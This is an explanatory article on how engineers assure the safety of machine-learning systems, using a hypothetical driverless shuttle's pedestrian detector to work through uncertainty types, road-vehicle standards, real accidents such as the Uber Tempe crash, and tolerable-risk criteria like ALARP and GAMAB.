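# Residual uncertainty and tolerable risk in AI systems: how engineers build and argue confidence in safe behaviour

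## What the decision to let an AI system operate rests on

Safety assurance is the work of showing, before a system enters service and throughout its use, that the harm it could do is small enough to accept. Nuclear power, rail, air traffic control and medical devices have long depended on it. AI systems make this work harder. A driverless vehicle, for example, operates in conditions that nobody can list in full, and its most important parts learn their behaviour from data, whereas older software follows a programmer's instructions. Nobody can prove that such a system will always behave safely, so engineers can only reduce their uncertainty about it and then judge whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

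Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles on a fixed route through a town. Cameras film the road ahead. A pedestrian detector marks the people in each frame, and other software brakes when a marked person is in the shuttle's path. The detector is a neural network, a program built by adjusting millions of numbers until its outputs fit the labels on a set of example images. The company claims the service will cause at most one serious injury per 10 million miles. Ten shuttles each driving 100 miles a day would take about 27 years to cover that distance.

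### The vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. *Safety aspects* defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as any potential source of harm. Software engineers tend to use "hazard" more narrowly, for a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The narrower sense suits the shuttle better. The hazard is then a shuttle rolling towards a person whom the detector has not marked. No harm has happened yet, and the person may step back or the detector may pick them up in the next frame.

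Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. The likelihood depends in turn on how often people are exposed, how often the hazardous event happens, and what chance they have of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some made-up figures show how these fit together. Say that someone steps out in front of the shuttle once every 1,000 miles. The detector misses one such person in 1,000 for so long that the shuttle cannot brake in time. One of these misses in ten ends in a serious injury, since the other people jump clear or get away with bruises. Then the risk per mile is

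1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

which is exactly the company's limit. (In practice the detector could not use up the whole allowance, because a passenger who breaks a hip when the shuttle brakes hard counts too.)

The detector's one miss in 1,000 is a failure rate, the probability of a hazardous failure per demand. A demand is an occasion on which the detector has to work. Engineers also state failure rates per hour or per mile, and here the rate is one in a million per mile. The concept fits hardware best. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the main safety standard for car electronics, defines failure rate for hardware elements only and treats it as constant. Software, which does not wear out, fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly, so its failure rate depends on how often its surroundings produce such inputs. The surroundings also affect exposure. If the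 shuttle moves to a street with a school, where people step out ten times as often, the risk rises tenfold even if the code stays the same.

For this reason a safety claim must specify the places, weather, traffic and users for which the company intends the shuttle. Standards call this the "operational design domain". Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim about a learned component makes sense only for a stated system, a stated role in that system, and a stated environment with its hazards. If the company has left snow out of the domain, its figure of one in 10 million does not apply on a snowy evening.

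ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a system can be safe by this definition and still injure someone. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" on a label. The risk that remains after all protective measures is called residual risk.

The company still has to persuade someone, perhaps a regulator or its own board, and it does so with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as the one about injuries per mile. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results, simulations and records from operation. The argument is the reasoning that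 connects the evidence to the claim, and outsiders easily overlook it. Test reports on the detector support a claim about injuries only if someone explains why the test images resemble the route, how long a miss has to last before it matters, and what else on the shuttle could hurt people.

### Assurance for ordinary software, and what learning does to it

Software safety standards differ between industries in their terms and recommended methods, but they share a few basic principles, according to *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly. The paper draws these principles from standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial electronics. It calls them "4+1" because there are four principles and one more that governs how thoroughly engineers must apply the four. All five assume something about how software is developed that does not fully hold for a component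 that learns from examples.

Engineers should begin with the hazards of the whole system and write requirements for whatever the software could contribute to them. Hawkins and colleagues want each requirement to name the specific failure. On some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream, the software read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the pump work correctly would have done little to prevent that error. The US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of trouble with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, about 1% of them involving deaths and 34% serious injuries, though software caused only some of that trouble.

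For the shuttle's detector, engineers can still do this up to a point. Paterson and colleagues describe how a learned object detector can miss an object, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong label, and engineers can trace each error to a hazard. But they cannot write a definition of "pedestrian" that covers a child half hidden by a van and a man carrying a ladder, and is exact enough to check a program against. If they could, the company would have had little need to train a network. Since no detector finds everyone, the requirement also has to allow some misses, so someone must derive a permissible miss rate from the injury claim.

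The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows why engineers must keep the intent of a requirement intact as they break it into finer ones. The aircraft landed in heavy rain and failed to slow down. The high-level requirement, never to deploy the spoilers or thrust reversers in the air, was sound. To implement it, the software released the spoilers only if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the reversers only if the weight condition was met. The pilot had banked the aircraft to counter an expected crosswind, which turned out to be a tailwind, so the aircraft came down on one side, and the wheel that touched the runway slid on water instead of spinning up. Neither condition held, and the pilot could not override the software. The aircraft hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people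 on board died. The software met its specification, but the specified conditions failed to recognise that the aircraft was on the ground.

Investigators at Warsaw could point to the rule that was wrong, but a learned detector has no such rule because a data set replaces the detailed specification. The shuttle's engineers go straight from "detect pedestrians on this route" to a large collection of labelled images, and the detector learns what they meant by "pedestrians" only if the images show it. If hardly any of the images show wheelchair users, the detector may do badly on wheelchair users, and a reviewer could read every project document without finding the mistake.

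Next, engineers have to show that the software satisfies its requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. The review board judged that engineers had not tested the software enough with brief signals from the touchdown sensors. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough. Engineers combine testing, expert review and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

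Testing, expert review and formal proof all give much weaker evidence about a neural network than about ordinary code. Someone testing ordinary code can read it, see that a whole range of inputs follows the same path, and let one test stand for the range. A single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, and nobody knows which frames the network treats alike, so detecting a person in one picture taken in drizzle is weak evidence that the network will detect a person in the next. Expert reviewers cannot read the network's trained numbers as they would read code. A proof needs a formal statement of what is to be proved, and there is no formal definition of "pedestrian" to use in one. Engineers therefore rely largely on statistics. They run the pedestrian detector on many images that it did not see in training and count the misses.

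Software can also meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false indications, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had rightly switched to a back-up. After a restart, however, it no longer treated the first accelerometer as faulty, and when the back-up also failed, it started using the first one again. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned to Perth. The fourth principle therefore requires engineers to find and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software itself, whether it comes from a design choice, as it did here, or from an error.

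An analyst with the design documents could have asked what happens to the list of faulty sensors after a restart. Such questions are hard to ask about a neural network, because training set its parameters and no engineer made the design decisions they amount to. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover the capabilities of AI systems after training, whereas conventional engineers define them beforehand. They mainly mean large generative models, whose behaviour changes with the wording of a request and with each update. The shuttle's detector has only one task, and the company can freeze it. But its engineers also learn where it fails mostly by watching it fail, and they will not find failures in conditions they never tried. Analysis of the software itself was a weakness in older practice too. Hawkins and colleagues found software hazard analysis to be the least discussed topic in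 the standards they compared.

The "+1" principle is that confidence in the other four, and so the effort spent establishing it, should be in proportion to how much the software contributes to the system's risk. Engineers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs for the Boeing 777's main flight computer because its failure could leave the crew unable to control the aircraft, with no backup. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection system. The two fail in sufficiently independent ways that the engineers could accept less evidence for the software. The quality of the evidence also matters, and depends partly on who produced it, what tools they used, and how independent they were of the developers.

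The detector in a driverless shuttle is more like the flight computer than the software at Sizewell, unless the company adds a separate safeguard. The principle still holds for learned components, but it is hard to apply because standards require more rigorous methods when the risk is high, and many of those methods work poorly on neural networks. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) therefore treats assurance comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems as a goal with gaps still to close.

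McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy does not overturn existing safety processes but does require supplementing them. Paterson and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that article, say flatly that the established methods for software components do not apply to learned ones. Both can be right, because safety work covers both the whole system and its components. Engineers find the shuttle's hazards and decide what the detector must never do at the system level, much as before. They need new methods to show that the detector, a learned component, meets those requirements.

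### The standards for road vehicles

If the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian, the standard that applies depends largely on the cause. If a camera or chip malfunctioned, it is ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and grades its requirements on four integrity levels, from A to D, the most stringent. The second edition, published in December 2018, is still current, but ISO is preparing a successor. On 14 October 2026 it opened twelve-week ballots on the drafts of the hardware part and the part on supporting processes. The draft *Road vehicles — Functional safety* expressly leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

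A detector can work without a fault and still miss a person standing against a low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind, which arise from gaps in the specification or limits of performance. It also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements in vehicles, with a focus on machine learning. Both are first editions, and ISO has listed both for revision.

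UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), by contrast, addresses the safety case as a whole. It covers how to build and evaluate a safety case for a vehicle that operates without human supervision, including the infrastructure and support services on which the vehicle's safety may rely. The latest edition, the third, added driverless trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

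### The three questions

A company can therefore follow every applicable standard, and the town may still not know whether to let the shuttles run. The town needs to know how large the risk is, how confident anyone can be in that estimate, and whether the risk is low enough and the confidence high enough.

The size of a risk is easy to confuse with the confidence in it. Suppose two companies each tell a town that their shuttles will cause at most one serious injury per 10 million miles. The first bases its claim on many years of driving the route and the second on simulations, so the town has far better grounds for believing the first. More evidence changes what people are entitled to believe about a shuttle, but not how dangerous it is on the day it arrives. People can also be highly confident that a risk is high. If a fleet seriously injures someone every 100,000 miles, there will soon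 be little doubt about its failure rate.

Confidence can be low because the road is unpredictable, because the engineers know too little about the detector, or because someone has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. No measurement can settle whether the answers are good enough, so the town has to judge. It has to set an acceptance criterion, which is a limit that the residual risk must meet, and decide how much doubt about meeting that limit it will accept. It might reasonably prefer a well-supported claim of one injury per 5 million miles to a poorly supported claim of one per 10 million.

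## Kinds of uncertainty and where they arise

If the shuttle company films its route for another year, it will know much better how often people step into the road. It still will not know whether someone will step out at 9:10 tomorrow, and the film may not show a hazard that first appears a week after filming ends. Safety engineers give these gaps in knowledge separate names because they call for different responses.

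Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. Newton's laws describe this universe completely, so anyone who knows the planets' positions and velocities can calculate where they will be at any later time. But an observer could instead record the planets' positions many times and estimate the probability of finding a planet in a given region. In this statistical model, a planet's position at a given moment is random. This is aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of observation removes it while the observer keeps to the model. The observer's estimated probabilities will also differ from the true ones. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that the observer is aware of, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that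 a model leaves out something relevant, such as a third planet that makes the other two move in a way neither model predicts.

On this account, chance depends on the choice of model, since the planets themselves are equally predictable throughout. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) instead treats chance as a property of the world, defining aleatory uncertainty as inherent variability that no further knowledge can reduce. The shuttle example suggests that Gansch and Adee's account is the better one, because people stepping into the road look random to a company that knows only the daily count, but much less random once it has the school's timetable.

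Werling and colleagues describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. In one of their simplified examples, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. Whether a sensor will miss the next pedestrian is aleatory, and its long-run miss rate is epistemic. If every miss rate counts as equally likely beforehand, the estimate after testing is (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), so even the sensor with the clean record gets 1/1,002. Another 9,000 encounters without a miss would bring that down to about 1/10,000, although the sensor itself would be no better than before. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same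 pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000. Engineers who tested the whole car without looking inside would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

### Fog, a carriage and a bicycle

Fog adds noise to the shuttle's camera images. For a given camera, the noise looks aleatory because filming more fog does not make any single picture clearer. More footage would still show how often the detector misses people in fog, and training on that footage may make it miss fewer. Adding a radar would reduce the uncertainty caused by the noise, because radio waves pass through fog more easily than light does, so this uncertainty is aleatory only if the shuttle has no sensor other than that camera.

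Suppose that none of the training images shows a horse-drawn carriage. If the engineers know this, their uncertainty is epistemic, and they can photograph some carriages and count the misses. If it has never occurred to anyone that carriages use the route, the uncertainty is ontological. It becomes epistemic once someone mentions that carriages are hired for summer weddings, even though the images and the network stay the same. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that an inaccurate model indicates epistemic uncertainty and a wrong one indicates ontological uncertainty, and that surprise is a sign of the latter. Observation can reduce ontological uncertainty too, but only by turning up the surprise, and nobody can say beforehand how much observation that will take. Filming all winter, for example, would miss carriages that use the route only in summer.

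A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is harder to classify. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. At each switch the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, and it often treated her as standing still. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, braking within its design limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software waited a second, as designed, and then planned a gradual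 slowdown. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had a television show streaming on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash.

The software reported no sensor or system failure. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes to a design that "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". For the car's model of the road, this was ontological uncertainty, but the people who built the model had surely heard of jaywalking. Four signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross there, and a one-day count three months later found 66 pedestrians on that stretch, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number. Calling the crash an unknown unknown would excuse an omission that the engineers could have found by asking around.

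Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and replayed the recorded sensor data through a new version. The company reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The replay is reasonable evidence that Uber had fixed this fault, but it provides little evidence about omissions that had not yet been found.

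### Where uncertainty enters the safety case

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) sort uncertainty by its source. Weather, traffic and people create uncertainty in the environment. Imperfect sensors and data create uncertainty in observations, such as a blurred frame or a wrongly labelled image. The network and other software that interpret those observations create uncertainty in the system. All three can occur together, as when a child runs out from behind a van, low sun washes out the picture, and the network has learned little from similar pictures.

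Burton and Herd link these sources to two kinds of weakness that ISO 21448 distinguishes. A specification insufficiency is a flaw in what the engineers asked for. They may have left out a situation, chosen a target that does not ensure safety, or relied on an assumption about the route that is no longer true. A performance insufficiency is a failure of the system to do what they asked for, such as when the detector misses people in scenes unlike its training images or gives different results for two almost identical frames. The Uber car had both. Its design did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and its labels for the same object kept changing. These changes were far more dangerous because the system erased an object's history each time it assigned a new label.

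Many specification insufficiencies come from the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The gap arises because the system, its surroundings and its interactions with people are complex and unpredictable, and because a machine takes over decisions from someone who understood the context. A bus driver told to stop for pedestrians will also slow down when a ball rolls into the road, without needing a written rule. The missing definition of "pedestrian" is only part of the gap for the shuttle's detector. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that engineers must also decide at what distance and degree of occlusion the detector must still find a person, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.

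A larger training set does not make up for a missing specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, including those that nobody has tried. Burton and Herd suggest a simpler requirement, that the system detect all obstacles, human or not, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian. The vehicle would then probably brake hard more often for objects such as cardboard boxes.

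All of these uncertainties contribute to assurance uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about whether the assurance argument is complete and valid. Burton and Herd treat it as a form of observation uncertainty because engineers can learn about the shuttle's remaining weaknesses only through tests, analyses and operating records, much as the shuttle's software gets information about the street only through cameras.

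### "Acceptably safe", and the gap between test and road

Burton and Herd express safety as a contract. Let I be the set of all possible inputs, i one of them, and M(i) the detector's output for it. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions, for instance that it is not snowing and the lens is clean. G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantee, for instance that it marks everyone within 40 metres. A perfect detector would satisfy

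∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

so that the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions do. No realistic detector achieves this. Burton and Herd therefore bring in P(i), the probability that input i occurs in the operating domain, and call a detector acceptably safe if

(Σ P(i) over all i with A(i) and G(i, M(i))) / (Σ P(i) over all i with A(i)) ≥ AC

The fraction is the probability that the detector meets its guarantee on an input that meets the assumptions, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. AC is the acceptance criterion, expressed here as a minimum success rate, so a limit of one failure per 1,000 demands means an AC of 0.999.

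The trouble is that nobody knows P(i) for a real street. Engineers instead compute a failure rate λ from samples,

λ = (samples with A but without G) / (samples with A)

and check whether 1 − λ is at least AC. This counts every sample equally, which is only right if the samples occur in the same proportions as on the road. Often the engineers cannot observe the guarantee directly either, and measure a stand-in such as the share of people found in single images. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the true rate in operation the assurance gap.

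Test conditions can differ widely from conditions in use. In an invented example, a company tests its person detector on 10,000 images with one person in each, and the detector misses 100 people, an error rate of 1%. Most of the images come from summer days, but in December many passengers travel before sunrise or after sunset, and it rains a lot.

| Condition | Test images | Misses in test | Miss rate | People per 10,000 in December | Expected misses |
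|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 20 |
| Dark and dry | 900 | 45 | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| Dark and raining | 100 | 10 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 420 |

The error rate on the road is 4.2%, although the detector is the same. If a 1% error rate had corresponded to one serious injury per 10 million miles, and injuries rose in proportion to misses, the December service would cause one every 2.4 million miles.

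A 95% confidence interval for the test result runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, well below 4.2%. The interval accounts only for chance in which images were drawn from the summer mix. Testing a million images in the same proportions would narrow it around the wrong number. If the company knows the December mix, it can correct the estimate as the table does. Even then, the rate for rainy nights rests on 100 images and could plausibly be anything from 5% to 18%, and that uncertainty alone could put the total anywhere from 3.2% to 5.7%. If the company doesn't know the mix, or the table lacks a row for some condition, it can't make the correction.

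Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics*, examined this problem in experiments that included traffic-sign recognition and found that single performance figures tend to be too optimistic. Their method lowers a test result to account for doubts about the data behind it, so this follows partly from the method. The finding still fairly describes the 1% figure, which was too optimistic because of the summer images.

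### A score for one output and doubt about the detector

Many detectors attach a score to each person they mark. According to Burton, a score of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of the marks with that score are correct. If its scores match its accuracy in this way, the detector is well calibrated. Each score applies to a single output, whereas the company is uncertain whether the detector as a whole misses 1% or 4.2% of the people on the route.

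The two are easy to mix up because machine-learning researchers use the same vocabulary for the model's predictions. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of the field, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguities in the data, such as measurement noise, and epistemic uncertainty to the model's limitations. Software can estimate both for a given frame, and a shuttle could slow down when they are high. But calibration is a test result, and like any other it depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose marks with a score of 0.8 are right 83% of the time by day and 50% after dark. If nine in ten of them come from daylight images, about 80% are right overall and the detector looks well calibrated. With the December mix, 63% are right. Calibration also doesn't account for people the detector misses entirely, because they get no score.

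### Where the numbers stop

Burton and Herd use a four-level scale from Dow (2012) to identify which uncertainties engineers can quantify. In BMW's three-sensor example, Level 1 is plain chance, such as whether the camera will miss the next pedestrian, and engineers describe it with a variance. Level 2 is how firmly the evidence supports an estimate. A thousand encounters leave a range of plausible miss rates, which engineers express as a confidence interval. Level 3 is whether the evidence is complete. Those thousand encounters may not include a rainy night, for example, though an expert can still offer a subjective probability.

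At level 4, engineers cannot be sure even of the structure of the situation. The figure of one in 91,000 depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog blinds two of them together in one encounter in 1,000, the car fails to brake about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts, and engineers could not detect this from the calculation. According to Dow, a probability is measurable only if people know the full range of outcomes and the structure that generates them. Otherwise, they can at best rank their doubts by size.

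Engineers can often describe a situation without knowing how likely it is. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call this scenario uncertainty. The shuttle's engineers can imagine a burst water main that sends pedestrians into the road, and decide what the shuttle should do, without statistics on burst mains along the route.

Burton and Herd rate uncertainty at each of the four levels using a scale from Bradley and Drechsler (2014) for how hard a judgement is. Certainty means full knowledge. Uncertainty is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability, and severe if there is only enough for a partial or imprecise one. Ignorance means there is too little information for any judgement. They propose that an assurance argument earns high confidence if its uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels. When they apply this test to a pedestrian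 detector, they find potentially severe uncertainty, and possibly ignorance, at level 4, because nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian. Their remedies are to simplify the requirement, restrict the environment and keep collecting evidence in operation. The ratings are their own judgements, and another assessor might well rate the same detector differently.

### Whether the categories change anything

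Engineers may doubt that classifying uncertainty is worth the effort. Werling and colleagues call the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty helpful but "not crucial", because probability theory can combine both into one estimate of risk. BMW used their framework to develop its traffic-jam system and win regulatory approval for it, which gives the doubt some practical support.

The distinction matters again when the estimated risk is too high. Werling and colleagues describe two options, changing the design or collecting data to replace pessimistic assumptions in the model. In one of their illustrative scenarios, a road user intrudes into the car's lane from congested traffic alongside, and the estimated injury rate is about ten times the whole budget. Their analysis shows that the car's own speed dominates the risk, so they limit how much faster it may go than traffic in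 the neighbouring lane. More data would have done little to lower the estimate, because it would mainly have confirmed that cars take longer to stop at higher speeds.

The estimate omits hazards that the engineers have overlooked. For these, Werling and colleagues rely on monitoring the fleet and on criteria for shutting the system down in areas where incidents cluster. Gansch and Adee likewise match remedies to kinds of uncertainty. They would first avoid uncertainty through simpler designs or a narrower operating domain. Redundant sensors help with much of the rest. Field observation is better suited to ontological uncertainty, which redundancy hardly reduces because designers can only build in what they know.

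The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty therefore affects what the team works on next more than it affects the estimate. Ontological uncertainty matters more, since an engineer who forgets about it will mistake the estimate for the whole risk. Finer divisions are less useful. Burton and McDermid distinguish specification, technical and assurance uncertainty, each of which may be statistical, scenario or ontological, but classifying the fog in the shuttle example this way could take a team a week and would not remove the need for the radar.

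## Criteria for tolerable risk

Suppose the shuttle company is right that its residual risk, the risk left after all protective measures, is one serious injury per 10 million miles. A residual risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context under a stated criterion. Someone has to choose that criterion, and the choice can determine whether the shuttle's risk counts as tolerable.

ISO/IEC treat "acceptable risk" as a synonym of "tolerable risk", but Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, separates the two. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a broadly acceptable risk is so small that people regard it as trivial in their daily lives. People put up with a tolerable risk to get a benefit, such as electricity or a job. They also expect someone to assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time.

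### Bands of risk and the duty to go lower

HSE sets its boundaries by an individual's annual risk of death. It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Anything in between is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE calls these figures guidelines, and limits vary by industry. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, explains in an account of nuclear risk for the general public that some hazards are more readily acceptable than others, so the same limits do not apply to all.

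The ten shuttles cover 365,000 miles a year, so the claimed rate implies an average of 0.0365 serious injuries a year. If one in ten of these is fatal and the risk falls evenly on 2,000 people who live along the route or ride the shuttles, each person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 550,000, near the bottom of the tolerable band.

The upper limit is usually easy to meet. About 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, and HSE itself says that the limits "rarely bite". Most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which required a mine owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave a measure out only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a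 glance"* gives two deliberately easy cases. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to save five employees from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

The shuttle's case is harder. Suppose a radar would halve the risk and cost £20,000 per shuttle, or £200,000 for the fleet. Over ten years it would prevent about 0.18 serious injuries. If preventing one is worth £500,000, the benefit is about £91,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the radar, but under ALARP the company should probably fit it, because the cost is little more than twice the benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion. At ten times the price the company could probably refuse. Nobody can say exactly at what price between those two the duty ends. HSE's guidelines always require the disproportion to be gross but do not define "gross", according to a circular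 on the ALARP test republished by UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators. HSE does say that the larger the initial risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before the company can refuse.

Inspectors seldom do this arithmetic. They usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, which hardly exists yet for driverless shuttles. For new technology, HSE advises companies to follow good practice where it exists and then ask what more they could do. If a better detector comes out next year, the company does not automatically have to fit it, but it should apply the same test.

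HSE combines a fixed limit with a cost test because each is inadequate on its own. A fixed limit tends to rest on unrealistic worst cases, while under a pure cost-benefit test a large enough benefit could justify any risk to an individual. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would avoid both problems, but HSE points out that furniture makers would then have to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

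### Comparison with existing risks

French railway engineers use a criterion called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use, though it may be worse in one respect if it makes up for it in another. Burton and McDermid point out that GAMAB suits cases where one system replaces another and data on the old one exist. But many AI functions have no technical predecessor, because people did the work before.

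A positive risk balance requires automated vehicles to cause less harm overall than human drivers would in the same traffic. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving endorsed this criterion in 2017. It is usually easier to meet than a fixed limit because human drivers injure many people.

Minimum endogenous mortality, another railway criterion, limits a new system's risk to a fraction of the risk of death people already face, rather than comparing the system with its predecessor. The baseline is the rate of death from accidents involving technology in the age group where that rate is lowest, children of about 5 to 15. Railway engineers customarily put it at 1 in 5,000 a year. Because everyone uses many technical systems at once, a new system may add no more than a twentieth of that to any individual's risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Children's death rates in rich countries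 have fallen well below the customary figure, so a limit recalculated today would be stricter.

The car industry standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if society's moral views make it unacceptable in the context. This definition describes the kind of judgement to make but sets no numerical limit. Burton and McDermid observe that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a quantitative criterion for how many unknown triggering conditions may remain. A triggering condition is a circumstance in operation, such as low sun, that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. A company that claims absence of unreasonable risk still has to take a number from one of the other criteria or defend one of its own.

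The criteria can lead to widely different judgements about the shuttle. Suppose it replaces a minibus whose professional drivers caused one serious injury per 15 million miles, while car drivers in the town cause one per 4 million. Suppose also that half of the shuttle's risk falls on 20 people who cross the road every day at a bend where the detector registers them late. Each of those 20 people then faces a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 11,000.

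| Criterion | Benchmark | Verdict on one serious injury per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | The minibus: one per 15 million miles | Fails |
| Positive risk balance | The town's car drivers: one per 4 million miles | Passes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for each person | Passes on average, fails for the 20 people at the bend |
| HSE's bands | Yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for each person, and ALARP | Within the limit even at the bend, but tolerable only if measures such as the radar are not reasonably practicable |

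GAMAB and the positive risk balance give different answers here because they compare the shuttle with different alternatives. The shuttle makes the town more dangerous if the minibus would otherwise go on running, but safer if the council is about to cancel the minibus and its passengers would drive. The right comparison depends on what would happen without the shuttle, and the company has an obvious interest in saying that people would drive.

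### From a criterion to a target for the detector

The engineers divide the permitted harm into smaller and smaller parts to work out how good the pedestrian detector has to be, which none of these criteria specifies.

The company might choose a positive risk balance, with the town's rate of one serious injury per 4 million miles as the benchmark. Because both that rate and the company's own estimate could be wrong, it allows a margin by setting its acceptance criterion at one per 10 million miles.

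The engineers assign half of the permitted injuries to missed pedestrians, which comes to one per 20 million miles, and keep the rest for harm such as passengers' falls and rear-end collisions. As before, someone steps out every 1,000 miles, and one in ten of the misses that last too long for the shuttle to brake ends in a serious injury. If p is the probability of such a long miss each time someone steps out, then

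1/1,000 × p × 1/10 = 1/20,000,000

so p may be at most 1 in 2,000.

The engineers now need a validation target, a measurable test threshold derived from the acceptance criterion. They could require 6,000 independent encounters without one long miss. If the true rate of long misses were 1 in 2,000 or worse, the detector would have less than a 5% chance of passing. On the road, 6,000 encounters would take about 6 million miles. Supporting the injury claim directly, with the same confidence, would take about 30 million miles without a serious injury, or 82 years of service. Setting the target for the detector therefore requires much less testing, but it relies on every factor in the calculation being right.

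The engineers have to study how misses cluster before they can set a target for single images. Suppose a long miss means that the detector fails to mark the person in ten frames in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a miss rate of q per frame would give a long miss with probability q¹⁰. Setting q¹⁰ = 1/2,000 gives q ≈ 0.47, so a detector that missed people in almost half of all frames would pass. That target is absurdly lax, because someone the detector misses in one frame looks nearly the same in the next, and the detector will probably miss them again. If misses always came in complete runs of ten, the permissible rate would be 1 in 2,000 per frame. Depending on the clustering, the target could lie anywhere between 0.05% and 47%.

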